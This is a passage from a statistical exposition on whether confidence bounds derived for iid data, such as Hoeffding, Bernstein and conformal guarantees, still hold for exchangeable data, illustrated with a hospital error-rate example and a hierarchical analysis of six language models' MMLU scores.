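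With 20 settings and the same tolerance, error probability and sample size as before, Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold for the average loss under Hoeffding's inequality from 6.6% to 4.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use sharper inequalities. They also recommend testing the settings in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure, which avoids the correction.

Both papers assume iid calibration data and prove their guarantees for every distribution, so the guarantees transfer. The risk at λ̂ depends on both q and the data, since λ̂ is computed from the data. We therefore let T(q) be the entire risk curve, which gives the risk at every λ, and let C be the set of curves whose value at λ̂ is at most α. The transfer result then applies as stated, and the guarantee concerns the risk under Θ. Because the losses change with λ, the exchangeable observations must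 be the cases themselves, each with its correct answer.

A similar guarantee exists for conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets whose usual guarantee covers only the next case. Once the calibration data are fixed, the sets have some actual error rate in later use. Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that, for iid data from any distribution and a nominal error rate ε, this actual rate is at most ε + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal rate of 10%, the actual rate is at most 13.9% with 95% confidence. By the transfer result, the same limit applies to the actual rate under Θ.

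The research note *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* is about whether a model's average loss on exchangeable training data can still bound its long-run average loss. It can whenever the bound holds with high probability for iid data from every distribution, because T(q) can again be a risk curve with one value for each model the learning algorithm might return.

### Where the average loss can fall

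Gottschling and Caprio prove three Hoeffding-type bounds for infinitely exchangeable losses in [0,1]. The sharpest controls the distance between X̄ and its random limit, the latent mean, and is the same bound we obtained by transfer. The other two replace this random limit with fixed sets.

The possible latent means are the means of distributions in the support of ρ, which consists of the distributions whose every neighborhood has positive probability. The probability that X̄ is at a distance of t or more from the set of these means is at most 2exp(−2nt²). The probability that X̄ exceeds the largest possible latent mean, μ₊, by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound holds for the probability that it falls below the smallest, μ₋, by t or more.

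Both bounds are weaker than the bound around the random limit and follow from it, because that limit always belongs to the set and the set lies within the interval. In the hospital example, the possible latent means are 5% and 35%. With 1,000 patients, the bound for the set implies that X̄ is within 4.3 percentage points of one of these means with 95% probability, and that an average of 20% is practically impossible. The bound for the interval doesn't exclude 20%, because it allows anything from 5% to 35% and a little beyond.

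Gottschling and Caprio caution that their results do not by themselves provide a usable confidence interval, because the set of possible means and its endpoints are generally unknown. The bound around the random limit does not have this limitation. It concerns the distance between X̄ and μ(Θ), so the staff can compute the interval for μ(Θ) as X̄ ± 4.3 points without knowing anything about other hospitals.

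The bounds for fixed sets are more useful for planning. Suppose the maker of the tool knows that no hospital has an error rate above 35%. Before anyone collects data, the maker can conclude that the average loss over 1,000 patients at a randomly picked hospital has at most a 5% chance of reaching 38.9%. By exchangeability, the same holds for any 1,000 patients in the sequence, as long as the selection doesn't depend on their losses.

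### Accuracy among the questions a system answers

Gu and colleagues apply the conditional argument to a ratio. Their system answers a question only if the winning answer's share of the weighted vote exceeds a threshold λ. They want to predict its selective accuracy, the probability that an answer is correct given that the system answers. Their predictor, Â(λ), is the fraction of correct answers among the calibration questions that pass the threshold.

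Selective accuracy is G(λ)/H(λ), where H(λ) is the probability that the system answers and G(λ) is the probability that it answers correctly. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical curves Ĝ and Ĥ are both within ε = √(ln(4/δ)/2n) of the true curves at every threshold. The empirical ratio Ĝ(λ)/Ĥ(λ) then differs from selective accuracy by at most 2ε/Ĥ(λ).

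For exchangeable questions, the same steps work given Θ. Let A_Θ(λ) be the selective accuracy under the latent distribution, and let s be the smallest probability of answering under Θ over the range of thresholds of interest. If s > 0 and n ≥ 2 ln(4/δ)/s², then with conditional probability at least 1 − δ given Θ,

|Â(λ) − A_Θ(λ)| ≤ (4/s) · √(ln(4/δ)/2n)

for every threshold in the range. The lower limit on n ensures that ε is at most s/2. The observed fraction of answered questions is then at least s/2, and replacing Ĥ(λ) by s/2 turns 2ε/Ĥ(λ) into 4ε/s. For selective accuracy under the marginal distribution, Gu and colleagues have to add a term that does not shrink as n grows.

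The certificate is valid but loose. In one experiment on grade-school mathematics with 200 calibration questions, the system answered 80% of the test questions and got about 95% of those right. For s = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the certificate gives a margin of ±52 percentage points. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would take about 22,000 calibration questions. At the smallest n that the condition allows, the bound equals 2, which is useless because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. The predictions were much closer to the observed accuracies than the certificate guarantees.

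The condition also involves s, which depends on the unknown Θ. In the iid case, Gu and colleagues consider only thresholds at which correct answers pass more often than wrong ones by some minimum margin, and this keeps s above zero. Under exchangeability, a margin that holds on average across latent distributions need not hold for each one. Some source of questions might be so hard that the vote never reaches the threshold, leaving no selective accuracy to predict. The intermediate bound 2ε/Ĥ(λ) requires no condition on s because it uses the observed fraction of answered questions instead. For the mathematics experiment, this bound is about 26 points if the system also answers 80% of the calibration questions.

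### Distributions for which the iid guarantee fails

The transfer result assumes that the iid guarantee holds for every distribution possible under ρ. If it holds only for a set of distributions with total probability w under ρ, the argument guarantees coverage of only w(1 − δ). We usually don't know ρ, so the safe choice is a bound that holds for every distribution on [0,1], as Hoeffding's does.

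The bell-curve interval is not such a bound. In simulations with iid losses, Bates and colleagues found that the one-sided version often fell short of its stated coverage when the true mean was small. Suppose that at a fifth of all hospitals the tool errs on one patient in a thousand. A sample of 1,000 patients at such a hospital has a 37% chance of containing no errors. The estimated variance is then zero, so the two-sided interval is the single point 0%, which misses the true rate of 0.1%. Coverage over all hospitals is therefore below 93%, even if the interval always contains the true rate at the others.

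At each hospital, the coverage of the bell-curve interval approaches 95% as n grows, provided the error rate is strictly between 0 and 1. Coverage averaged over hospitals therefore approaches 95% too. But no n is large enough for all error rates, because for any n, some rates are so low that the sample will probably contain no errors. So an approximate guarantee for iid data gives only an approximate guarantee for exchangeable data, and how large n has to be depends on ρ.

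### Calibration and test losses from different hospitals

Bates and colleagues require the calibration and test data to come from the same distribution. For exchangeable data, this has to mean the same latent distribution. Suppose the calibration patients come from one randomly picked hospital and the test patients from another, picked independently. Every patient has a 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis, so the marginal distributions are identical. But half the time the two hospitals are of different types, and the first hospital's interval then almost certainly misses the second's error rate, so its coverage for the second hospital is only about 50%.

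A threshold fails in the same way. If staff at a 5% hospital choose one that keeps the risk below 10% there, the guarantee does not rule out a much higher risk at a 35% hospital. The same can happen within one hospital if it replaces its scanner between calibration and use.

Infinite exchangeability of the combined sequence of calibration and test cases rules this out, because de Finetti's theorem then provides a single Θ for all of them. Exchangeability within each group is not enough. *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data* suggests treating each data source as an independent copy of the same exchangeable process, which gives every source its own Θ. One question in the note is whether results from other sources could tighten the bound for a given source. The transfer result alone cannot do this, because it uses data from only one latent distribution.

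### A variance that is too small for this hospital

Some bounds contain a constant that describes the distribution of the losses. This constant must be valid for the distribution given Θ, and a value that is valid for the marginal distribution may not be.

The range of the losses causes no trouble. If every loss lies in [0,1], then almost every latent distribution also gives all its probability to [0,1], so Hoeffding's inequality transfers without adjustment. The variance behaves differently. Bernstein's inequality, in the form that the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses, requires an upper bound ν on the variance of a single loss. For iid losses in [0,1] it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

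μ ≤ X̄ + √(2ν ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

In the hospital example, Bernstein's inequality requires ν to be at least the variance at the hospital being studied, which can exceed the marginal variance. The marginal probability of an error is 20%, so the marginal variance is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16. The variance is 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.0475 at a 5% hospital and 0.35 · 0.65 = 0.2275 at a 35% hospital. With 1,000 patients, setting ν = 0.16 gives a 95% upper limit of X̄ plus 3.2 points, but the inequality does not justify that limit at a 35% hospital. With ν = 0.2275, the staff would have to add 3.8 points, only slightly less than the 3.9 that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

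The unjustified limit works here because Bernstein's inequality has some slack. At a hospital where the true rate is 35%, the limit falls below that rate only about 2% of the time. The slack is not enough for a more extreme mixture. Suppose the tool never errs at 99% of hospitals and errs on half of patients at the other 1%. The marginal variance is then about 0.005, and the supposed 95% limit adds only 0.6 percentage points to X̄. At the bad hospitals, where the variance is 0.25, this limit is too low about a third of the time. Coverage over all hospitals is still above 95%, but only because bad hospitals are rare. At a stated confidence of 99.9%, even the overall coverage is too low, at about 99.75%.

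Averaging over Θ does not fix this problem, because the variance given Θ can be much larger than the marginal variance at particular hospitals, even though it is never larger on average. In the original example, the marginal variance of 0.16 is the sum of the average variance given Θ, 0.1375, and the variance of the latent mean, 0.0225.

The same issue arises for unbounded losses, for which Bates and colleagues assume a bound on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. In the hospital example, this ratio is 2 for the marginal distribution, about 1.4 at a hospital with a 35% error rate and about 4.4 at one with a 5% error rate. A bound of 2 would therefore be too small at the 5% hospitals.

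One remedy is to use the largest variance possible for losses in [0,1], which is 0.25, but this gives up the advantage over Hoeffding's inequality. Another is to estimate the variance from the same losses. Maurer and Pontil did this in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009). Their bound replaces ν with the sample variance ν̂ and pays for the estimate with slightly larger terms:

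μ ≤ X̄ + √(2ν̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The sample variance depends only on differences between patients at the same hospital, so it estimates the variance given Θ. The bound holds for every distribution on [0,1] and requires no constant from outside the data, so it also holds conditionally on Θ. With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the staff would typically add 2.7 points to X̄ at a 5% hospital and 5.0 points at a 35% hospital, compared with 3.9 at either under Hoeffding's inequality. Bates and colleagues found that a newer bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which also adapts to the variance, was tighter for losses that can take values between 0 and 1. For 0/1 losses, they recommend the exact binomial limit. Both hold for every distribution of the kind they cover, so the staff can use either without knowing their hospital's type.

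## Why the interval can miss the average over latent distributions

The staff's interval of X̄ plus or minus 4.3 percentage points covers their own hospital's error rate at least 95% of the time. A regulator who read it as an interval for the average across hospitals would almost always be wrong. The interval contains the marginal mean of 20% only if the observed error rate among the 1,000 patients is between about 15.7% and 24.3%. At a hospital with a 5% error rate, this would require at least 158 errors, but the expected number is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. At a hospital with a 35% error rate, it would require at most 242 errors, but the expected number is 350, with a standard deviation of about 15. The probability that the interval covers the marginal mean is therefore less than one in a billion.

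Collecting more patients from the same hospital lowers the coverage. With 50 patients, the half-width is 19 points and the interval contains the 20% average about 82% of the time. Coverage falls to about 31% with 100 patients and about 3% with 200. The small samples do better only because their intervals are wider. In large samples, a one-sided upper limit lies above 20% at the 35% hospitals and below it at the 5% hospitals, so it holds half the time, which is better than the two-sided interval but still far short of 95%.

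The same thing happens for any infinitely exchangeable losses whose latent mean varies. As n grows, X̄ converges to the latent mean μ(Θ) and the half-width shrinks to zero, so the interval eventually excludes μ whenever μ(Θ) differs from μ. In the long run, its coverage of μ can't exceed the probability that μ(Θ) = μ. For Pólya's urn that probability is zero, and coverage falls more slowly than for the hospitals. The interval contains the marginal mean of ½ with probability 8.5% after 1,000 draws and 2.7% after 10,000.

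In an example from Gottschling and Caprio, every loss is a copy of one fair coin toss, so the average is 0 or 1 at every sample size, ½ away from the marginal mean μ. Independent fair coin tosses have the same marginal distribution, but their average converges to ½. So no formula that uses only n and the distribution of a single loss can give a shrinking interval that covers μ for every exchangeable sequence. Ramdas and Manole's inequality gives an interval for μ under exchangeability alone, but Gottschling and Caprio point out that its margin does not shrink as the sample grows.

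### Correlation and effective sample size

We can express the problem as a shortage of data. The covariance between two patients' losses is 0.0225 and the variance of one loss is 0.16, so their correlation r is 0.0225/0.16, or 0.14. The variance of an average of n losses, each with variance σ² and every pair with correlation r, is

Var(X̄) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

An average of m independent losses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size,

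m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of 1,000 patients at one hospital estimates the marginal mean about as precisely as the average of seven patients from seven separately chosen hospitals. Ten patients at one hospital are equivalent to 4.4 patients from separate hospitals, and a hundred are equivalent to 6.7. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/r, which is 7.1.

A correlation of 0.14 between patients matters because 1,000 patients form about half a million pairs. Even a correlation of 0.01 would cap the effective sample size at 100.

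The effective sample size matches only the variance. A sample of seven patients from seven hospitals would most often contain one error, which gives an average of 14%. The average at a single hospital is almost never near 14%, because it stays close to either 5% or 35%.

### Sampling fluctuation and latent fluctuation

Lin and colleagues separate the two sources of error. For the average loss, their decomposition is

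X̄ − μ = (X̄ − μ(Θ)) + (μ(Θ) − μ).

The difference X̄ − μ(Θ) is the sampling fluctuation, which arises because the staff saw only some of the hospital's patients. The difference μ(Θ) − μ is the latent fluctuation, which arises because they saw only one hospital. In the example, the sampling fluctuation is typically about a point, while the latent fluctuation is always either 15 points up or 15 points down. The transfer result concerns only the sampling fluctuation.

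To bound the sum, Lin and colleagues assume that the latent fluctuation is subgaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Precisely, a quantity U with mean zero is subgaussian with variance proxy σ² if the expectation of exp(λU) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ. A normal variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality. For other variables, the proxy is at least as large as the variance and can be much larger.

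Their theorem covers any statistic f that changes by at most cᵢ when the i-th observation changes. If the latent fluctuation of f has proxy σ²_mix, then

P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(2σ²_eff)), where σ²_eff = ¼Σcᵢ² + σ²_mix.

The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality. Let W be the sampling fluctuation of f. Given Θ, the observations are independent, so the conditional expectation of exp(λW) is at most exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8). This bound is the same for every Θ, so we can take it outside the average over Θ and multiply it by the corresponding bound for the latent fluctuation. Markov's inequality, with the best choice of λ, then gives the tail bound.

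For an average of n losses, each cᵢ is 1/n, so ¼Σcᵢ² is 1/(4n). If σ²_mix is zero, the theorem reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. In the hospital example, the smallest valid σ²_mix is 0.0225, and with 1,000 patients 1/(4n) is only 0.00025. The 95% half-width is then 41 points, and it would stay at nearly 41 however many more patients from the same hospital were added.

Much milder variation between sources can also make an interval unreliable. In a simulation, Lin and colleagues draw the latent mean from a bell-shaped distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, then draw 2,000 losses. Hoeffding's half-width is 3.0 points, but an interval with that half-width covers the marginal mean only about 45% of the time. Including the latent proxy increases the half-width to 13.9 points. They also construct sequences for which the bound's exponent is asymptotically exact, so in general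 we cannot drop σ²_mix or replace it with something smaller.

Gu and colleagues arrive at a similar extra term for their system that declines to answer some questions. Let H be the marginal probability that it answers at a given threshold, H_Θ the probability under the latent distribution, and Ĥ the fraction it answered in calibration. Then |Ĥ − H| is at most |Ĥ − H_Θ| + |H_Θ − H|. More calibration questions reduce the sampling part, but nothing makes |H_Θ − H| shrink. They therefore define a heterogeneity radius, r_H(δ′), as the (1 − δ′)-quantile of |H_Θ − H|. The probability G of answering correctly has its own radius, r_G. With probability at least 1 − δ, Ĥ is within

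√(ln(8/δ)/(2n)) + r_H(δ/4)

of H, and the corresponding bound holds for G at the same time. Both radii enter the final bound on selective accuracy, which is G/H.

Suppose that half of all question sources are easy, and the system answers 90% of their questions and gets 95% of those right. For the other half, it answers 10% and gets 50% of those right. The marginal selective accuracy is 90.5%, rather than the 72.5% average of the two accuracies, because most answered questions come from easy sources. Each radius is about 40 points, which makes the final bound useless. Gu and colleagues conclude that the claim about accuracy under the latent distribution is the safe one.

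We can define a radius for average losses in the same way, as a quantile of |μ(Θ) − μ|. For the hospitals it is 15 points at every level, so the half-width for the marginal mean is 15 + 4.3, or 19.3 points, less than half of what the subgaussian bound gives. The radius helps even more when extreme sources are rare. Lin and colleagues consider a latent mean that is ½ with probability 1 − ε and otherwise 0 or 1, each with probability ε/2. The smallest and largest possible means are 0 and 1, so bounds based on them are uninformative. σ²_mix does tend to zero with ε, but very slowly. With n = 1,000, the subgaussian half-width is 42 points at ε = 1% and still 26 at ε = one in a million. At ε = 1% the 99% quantile of |μ(Θ) − μ| is zero, so we can reserve one percentage point of the error probability for extreme sources and use Hoeffding's inequality for the rest, which gives a half-width of 4.4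 points.

The subgaussian proxy works better than a quantile when an average combines many independent latent draws, because only the proxies of independent terms can be added. Both bounds require outside knowledge of how latent distributions vary. Since average losses lie between 0 and 1, a proxy of ¼ is always valid, but it gives a half-width of more than 100 percentage points.

### Why one sequence cannot reveal the latent variance

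The staff cannot estimate σ²_mix from their own records, because a thousand patients at one hospital contain a single draw of Θ. Losses are independent within a hospital, so the sample correlation between successive patients' losses will be roughly zero instead of 0.14. The sample variance will be about 0.05 or 0.23, depending on the hospital's type, instead of the marginal 0.16. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, gives a standard error of only 0.7 points at a 5% hospital or 1.5 at a 35% hospital, but the standard deviation of X̄ around the marginal mean is 15 points.

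No cleverer method would succeed, because the records of a hospital with a 35% error rate look the same whether error rates vary between hospitals or are 35% everywhere. The latent variance is 0.0225 in the first case and zero in the second, and no estimate computed from the same records can be reliably close to both values.

For the same reason, no valid test of the iid assumption rejects infinitely exchangeable data more often than its false-alarm rate allows. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) therefore presents its test of exchangeability as a test of the iid assumption too. Gottschling and Caprio quote a related 1979 result by Arnold, who found "no nontrivial, unbiased or invariant test" of iid errors against exchangeable ones in linear models. Vovk shows that the iid and exchangeability assumptions also allow exactly the same prediction sets if we predict the rest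 of an infinite sequence by excluding the continuations that a test would reject.

Some exchangeable data look different from iid data, but they cannot be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) gives the example of a shuffled deck of 52 cards. Halfway through the deck, no card has appeared twice, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the 26 draws were independent. The paper also considers large datasets collected from the internet. If every item in a shuffled dataset appears exactly twice, we can reject the iid assumption, because independent draws that produced so many pairs would also have produced some triples. If the dataset contains no duplicates and the set of possible items is unlimited, no valid test based on how often items appear can reject the iid assumption.

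### Data from several hospitals

To learn about the marginal mean, we need several draws of Θ. Suppose someone picks J hospitals independently and collects m losses at each. The latent fluctuations then partly cancel, and the overall average has variance

Var(μ(Θ))/J + E[Var(X₁ | Θ)]/(Jm).

The latent variance is divided by the number of hospitals, and only the variance within hospitals is divided by the number of patients. The table shows different ways to collect data from 1,000 patients.

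| Hospitals | Patients at each | Standard deviation of the overall average | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 points | 7 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.8 points | 35 |
| 20 | 50 | 3.6 points | 127 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 points | 441 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points | 1,000 |

With 20 hospitals, sampling far more than 50 patients at each would reduce the standard deviation only from 3.6 to 3.4 points. With one patient at each of 1,000 hospitals, the losses are iid and Hoeffding's interval of plus or minus 4.3 points covers the marginal mean. However, we could not tell from those data how much hospitals differ, because we need at least two patients from some hospitals to separate the latent variance from the variance within hospitals.

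Clustered standard errors put this into practice. Instead of treating patients as the independent units, we use the hospital averages X̄₁, …, X̄_J. When the hospitals are equally large, the standard error of the overall average X̄ is

√(Σ(X̄ⱼ − X̄)²/(J(J − 1))).

The spread of the hospital averages already reflects the correlation between patients, so we don't need to know that correlation. For 20 hospitals with 50 patients each, the standard error is typically about 3.6 points. Student's t distribution, which allows for having only 20 averages, gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 7.4 points. The usual formula for 1,000 independent patients gives plus or minus 2.5 points, and that interval covers the marginal mean only about half the time.

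The clustered interval is an approximation that can fail badly when there are few hospitals and unusual ones are rare. In the extreme mixture from the previous section, the tool never errs at 99% of hospitals and errs on half of patients at the rest, so the marginal mean is 0.5%. A sample of 20 hospitals contains no bad ones 82% of the time. Every hospital average and the standard error are then zero, so the interval is the single point 0%. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 20 hospital averages avoids this failure, but its half-width is 30 percentage points.

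The right interval also depends on which average is being estimated. A company that owns these 20 hospitals and cares about no others wants the average of their 20 latent means. Given those latent distributions, the 1,000 losses are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not require them to have the same distribution, so the half-width is again 4.3 points. Someone who wants to generalise to hospitals outside the sample needs the wider interval.

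That generalisation assumes the hospitals are independent draws from the population of interest. If all 20 are in one country and error rates differ between countries, the hospitals share a latent factor, the country. Adding hospitals in that country then brings the average closer to the country's mean, which may differ from the worldwide mean just as one hospital's error rate differs from 20%.

### Predicting for a hospital not yet seen

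The number of groups also limits predictions about individual cases in a new group. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, study data such as exam results, where students are exchangeable within a school but not between schools. Exchangeability within a school is enough for valid predictions about the next student at a school already in the data. They note that predictions for a student at a new school require stronger assumptions connecting the schools.

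*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) assumes that each group's distribution is drawn independently from a common law and that observations are iid within groups. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) requires only exchangeability at both levels. Suppose we want an upper limit on the prediction error for the first patient at a new hospital. In the version of Lee, Barber and Willett's method that Mallick and colleagues describe, each of K calibration hospitals gets weight 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its patients' prediction errors. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which represents the new hospital. For 90% coverage, the limit is the 90% quantile of this weighted list.

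With 20 hospitals, that limit is the 94.5% quantile of the observed errors. With nine, it is the largest observed error. With fewer than nine, it is infinite, even if each hospital has thousands of patients.

Results from a few of the new hospital's patients give us information about its Θ, but we cannot simply add them to the calibration data, because the new hospital's sample size may have been determined differently from the others'. Mallick and colleagues restore the symmetry by choosing a larger hospital at random, removing that hospital from calibration and assigning its size to the new one. Their method treats the errors for the new hospital's missing patients as infinite. It can also use some of the available patients to adjust the predictions to that hospital, but the coverage guarantee is still an average over hospitals.

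### Six language models on MMLU

Lin and colleagues apply their hierarchical version of the bound to language-model scores on MMLU, with its 57 subjects in place of hospitals. They gave all 14,042 test questions to six small open models, three from Google's Gemma family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each model they computed the subject average, the equally weighted mean of its 57 subject accuracies.

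Accuracy varied greatly by subject. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, answered 39.0% of questions correctly in its worst subject and 95.3% in its best. The table compares the 95% half-widths we get if we assume all answers are independent with those under the hierarchical model.

| Model | Subject average | Half-width, independent answers | Half-width, hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.53% | 0.82 points | 3.29 points |
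| Gemma 2 2B | 54.61% | 0.83 points | 4.79 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.54% | 0.82 points | 5.20 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.27% | 0.82 points | 4.01 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.54% | 0.75 points | 5.26 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.44% | 0.72 points | 4.70 points |

In the hierarchical model, a language model has a latent accuracy in each subject, and its answers within a subject are independent given that accuracy. Within each domain, such as the humanities, the latent accuracies are draws from a common distribution. Lin and colleagues hold the four domains fixed because four are too few to estimate well how domains vary. The wider intervals therefore describe performance on new subjects from the same four domains.

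The hierarchical half-widths are four to seven times as large as those for independent answers, partly because they use a conservative tail bound instead of the bell-curve formula. Hoeffding's inequality for 14,042 independent answers would give a half-width of 1.15 points, and the hierarchical half-widths are about three to five times that. Bell-curve formulas can also be used for both. The standard deviations of the subject accuracies range from 9.7 to 16.9 points, so clustered standard errors give half-widths of 2.5 to 4.4 points, which are three to more than five times the half-width for independent answers. Most of the widening therefore comes from differences between subjects.

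To check that these differences were not just noise from the particular questions, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions in half and computed each model's accuracy on both halves. Within each domain, they correlated the two halves' accuracies across subjects and averaged the correlation over 500 random splits. If a model's latent accuracy were the same in every subject, the correlations would be near zero. The correlation was positive for all 24 combinations of model and domain, ranging from 0.66 for Qwen3 0.6B in science and mathematics to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities. Splitting a fixed set of questions lowers these correlations slightly, because when one half gets more of the easy questions, the other gets fewer.

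The correlations are good evidence that subjects differ persistently in difficulty for a given model. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the hierarchy, because they would also be high if the 57 subjects were a hand-picked list rather than draws from a population. Lin and colleagues describe the correlations as diagnostics that cannot prove infinite exchangeability. They also acknowledge that the domains are coarse. College biology and college mathematics share a domain but require different skills.

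Lin and colleagues estimate the latent proxy for each model and domain by fitting a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of distributions on [0,1], to the subject accuracies. The proxy is 1/(4(a + b + 1)), where a and b are the fitted parameters. This formula is valid for every beta distribution and usually larger than necessary, so the intervals are conservative if the fitted distribution is right. But each fit uses only about 14 subjects on average, and the half-widths do not include the uncertainty in a and b. The theorem guarantees coverage when the proxy is valid, so the figures in the table are model-based estimates without that guarantee. They also do not account for errors in MMLU's questions and answer key.

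Qwen3 8B scored 3.9 points higher than Gemma 2 9B. Their intervals are far apart if we assume answers are independent, but the wider intervals from the hierarchical model overlap. This overlap does not show that the models are equally good, because both took the same test and a subject that is hard for one is often hard for the other. To compare them, we should compute the difference between their accuracies in each subject and estimate the uncertainty from how much that difference varies across subjects.

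## Finite samples: bounds on the average loss of an actual test batch

The hospital staff may care more about the error rate among their next 1,000 patients than about the long-run rate. Their interval of X̄ plus or minus 4.3 points is slightly too narrow for this purpose, because it allows for chance in the calibration sample but not for chance variation among the next 1,000 patients. If the long-run rate were 50%, the interval would contain the error rate of those patients only about 94% of the time.

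A somewhat wider interval restores the guarantee. The guarantee then also holds when there is no latent distribution, which matters because every real batch is finite and de Finetti's theorem ensures a latent distribution only for infinite sequences.

### Finite sequences without a latent distribution

Suppose a hat contains two cards, one marked 1 and the other −1, and someone draws both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. Each draw has expectation 0 and their product is always −1, so their covariance is −1. If the draws were iid given a latent distribution, their covariance would equal the variance of that distribution's mean, which can't be negative, so no such latent distribution exists.

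We can also see this without covariances. If the draws were independent given a random probability θ of drawing a 1, the probability of two 1s would be the average of θ². Two 1s are impossible, so θ would always have to be 0. But two −1s are also impossible, so θ would always have to be 1, which is a contradiction.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when an auditor shuffles 2,000 patient records that contain exactly 400 errors. Each error the auditor finds leaves fewer for the remaining records, so the covariance between two records is negative. It equals −0.16/1,999, or about −0.00008, where 0.16 is the variance of a single record. Each covariance is tiny, but summed over all pairs they exactly cancel the variances of the individual records, because the total is always 400.

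An exchangeable sequence is extendible to length N if it has the same distribution as the start of some exchangeable sequence of length N. The two cards are not extendible to length three. Among any three observations with two possible values, at least two must agree, so each pair in an exchangeable triple agrees with probability at least ⅓, but the cards never agree. The pair of 0/1 variables from the first section, with probabilities 1/8 and 3/8, agrees with probability ¼, so it isn't extendible to length three either.

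Any exchangeable sequence of negatively correlated losses can be extended only to a limited length. The variance of an average of N losses with pairwise correlation r is proportional to 1 + (N − 1)r, and a variance can't be negative, so r must be at least −1/(N − 1). This limit approaches zero as N grows, so a long exchangeable sequence can have only slight negative correlation.

### The Diaconis–Freedman bound

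In 1980, Diaconis and Freedman measured how close the start of a finite exchangeable sequence is to a mixture of iid sequences. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the first n observations of an exchangeable sequence of length N. Then there is a mixing measure ρ such that, for every event A concerning these n observations,

|P(A) − ∫ qⁿ(A) ρ(dq)| ≤ n(n − 1)/(2N).

If each observation has only c possible values, the difference is also at most cn/N.

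The general bound comes from the urn argument in the proof of de Finetti's theorem, which compares draws with and without replacement from the list of all N values. The two can differ only if the draws with replacement include the same place on the list twice. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability 1/N. The measure ρ is the law of the empirical distribution of the whole list.

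For 20 losses from an exchangeable sequence of 2,000, the general bound is 9.5 percentage points. For 0/1 losses, the bound with c = 2 is 2 points. A 95% interval computed from 20 0/1 losses with an iid formula therefore covers the average of all 2,000 at least 93% of the time.

For the staff's 1,000 calibration losses out of 2,000, the bound is useless. Even for 0/1 losses it equals 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. For the bound to fall to one percentage point, the losses would have to come from an exchangeable sequence of 200,000, or about 50 million under the general bound, which allows losses to take any value. These figures are so large because the bound covers every possible event, including many unrelated to averages.

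### Mixtures with negative weights

De Finetti's formula holds for every finite exchangeable sequence if ρ can assign negative weights. Vovk cites Kerns and Székely for a full account of this result, which requires no assumption about the space of observations. For the two cards, we can give weight 2 to a fair coin, −½ to a coin that always shows 1, and −½ to a coin that always shows −1. The weights add up to 1. Two 1s then have probability 2 · ¼ − ½ = 0, and a 1 followed by a −1 has probability 2 · ¼ = ½, as required.

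However, the transfer argument for confidence bounds fails when weights are negative, because it averages inequalities over ρ and a negative weight reverses an inequality. For example, two iid draws from {1, −1} differ with probability at most ½, whatever their distribution, but the two cards always differ. Vovk calls the representation a mathematical curiosity with no implications for hypothesis testing.

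### How much weaker exchangeability is at a fixed length

Vovk also measures the gap between exchangeability and the iid assumption when the number of observations N is fixed in advance. Suppose the observations are the numbers 1 to N in random order. This sequence is exchangeable and never contains a repeat. Under an iid law, the probability of seeing each number exactly once is at most N!/Nᴺ, which is reached when all N numbers are equally likely. With seven observations, this maximum is about 0.6%.

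No event produces a larger gap, because an event's highest probability under an exchangeable law is at most Nᴺ/N! times its highest probability under an iid law. This factor grows almost as fast as eᴺ.

The gap is much smaller for 0/1 data, where the factor grows only like the square root of N, but it can still make an iid guarantee worthless. In 1,000 iid coin tosses, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52%, however biased the coin, so one can predict with more than 97% confidence that the number of heads will not be 500. If the tosses are instead a shuffled list of 500 heads and 500 tails, the sequence is still exchangeable, but the prediction always fails.

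A guarantee proved for iid data always holds for an infinite exchangeable sequence, but it may fail for a finite one. Vovk notes that Kolmogorov objected to infinite sequences because nobody observes one. But de Finetti's theorem can still apply in practice if observations arrive one at a time with no fixed end and we assume exchangeability however long the sequence gets. If we assume exchangeability only for a particular set of 2,000 patients, we need another argument.

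### How the latent mean cancels

First suppose that the sequence is infinitely exchangeable. Let X̄_cal be the average of n calibration losses and X̄_test the average of m test losses. In the difference X̄_cal − X̄_test, each calibration loss has coefficient 1/n and each test loss has coefficient −1/m. These coefficients add up to zero. Given Θ, every loss has expectation μ(Θ), so the expected difference is

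n · (1/n) · μ(Θ) − m · (1/m) · μ(Θ) = 0,

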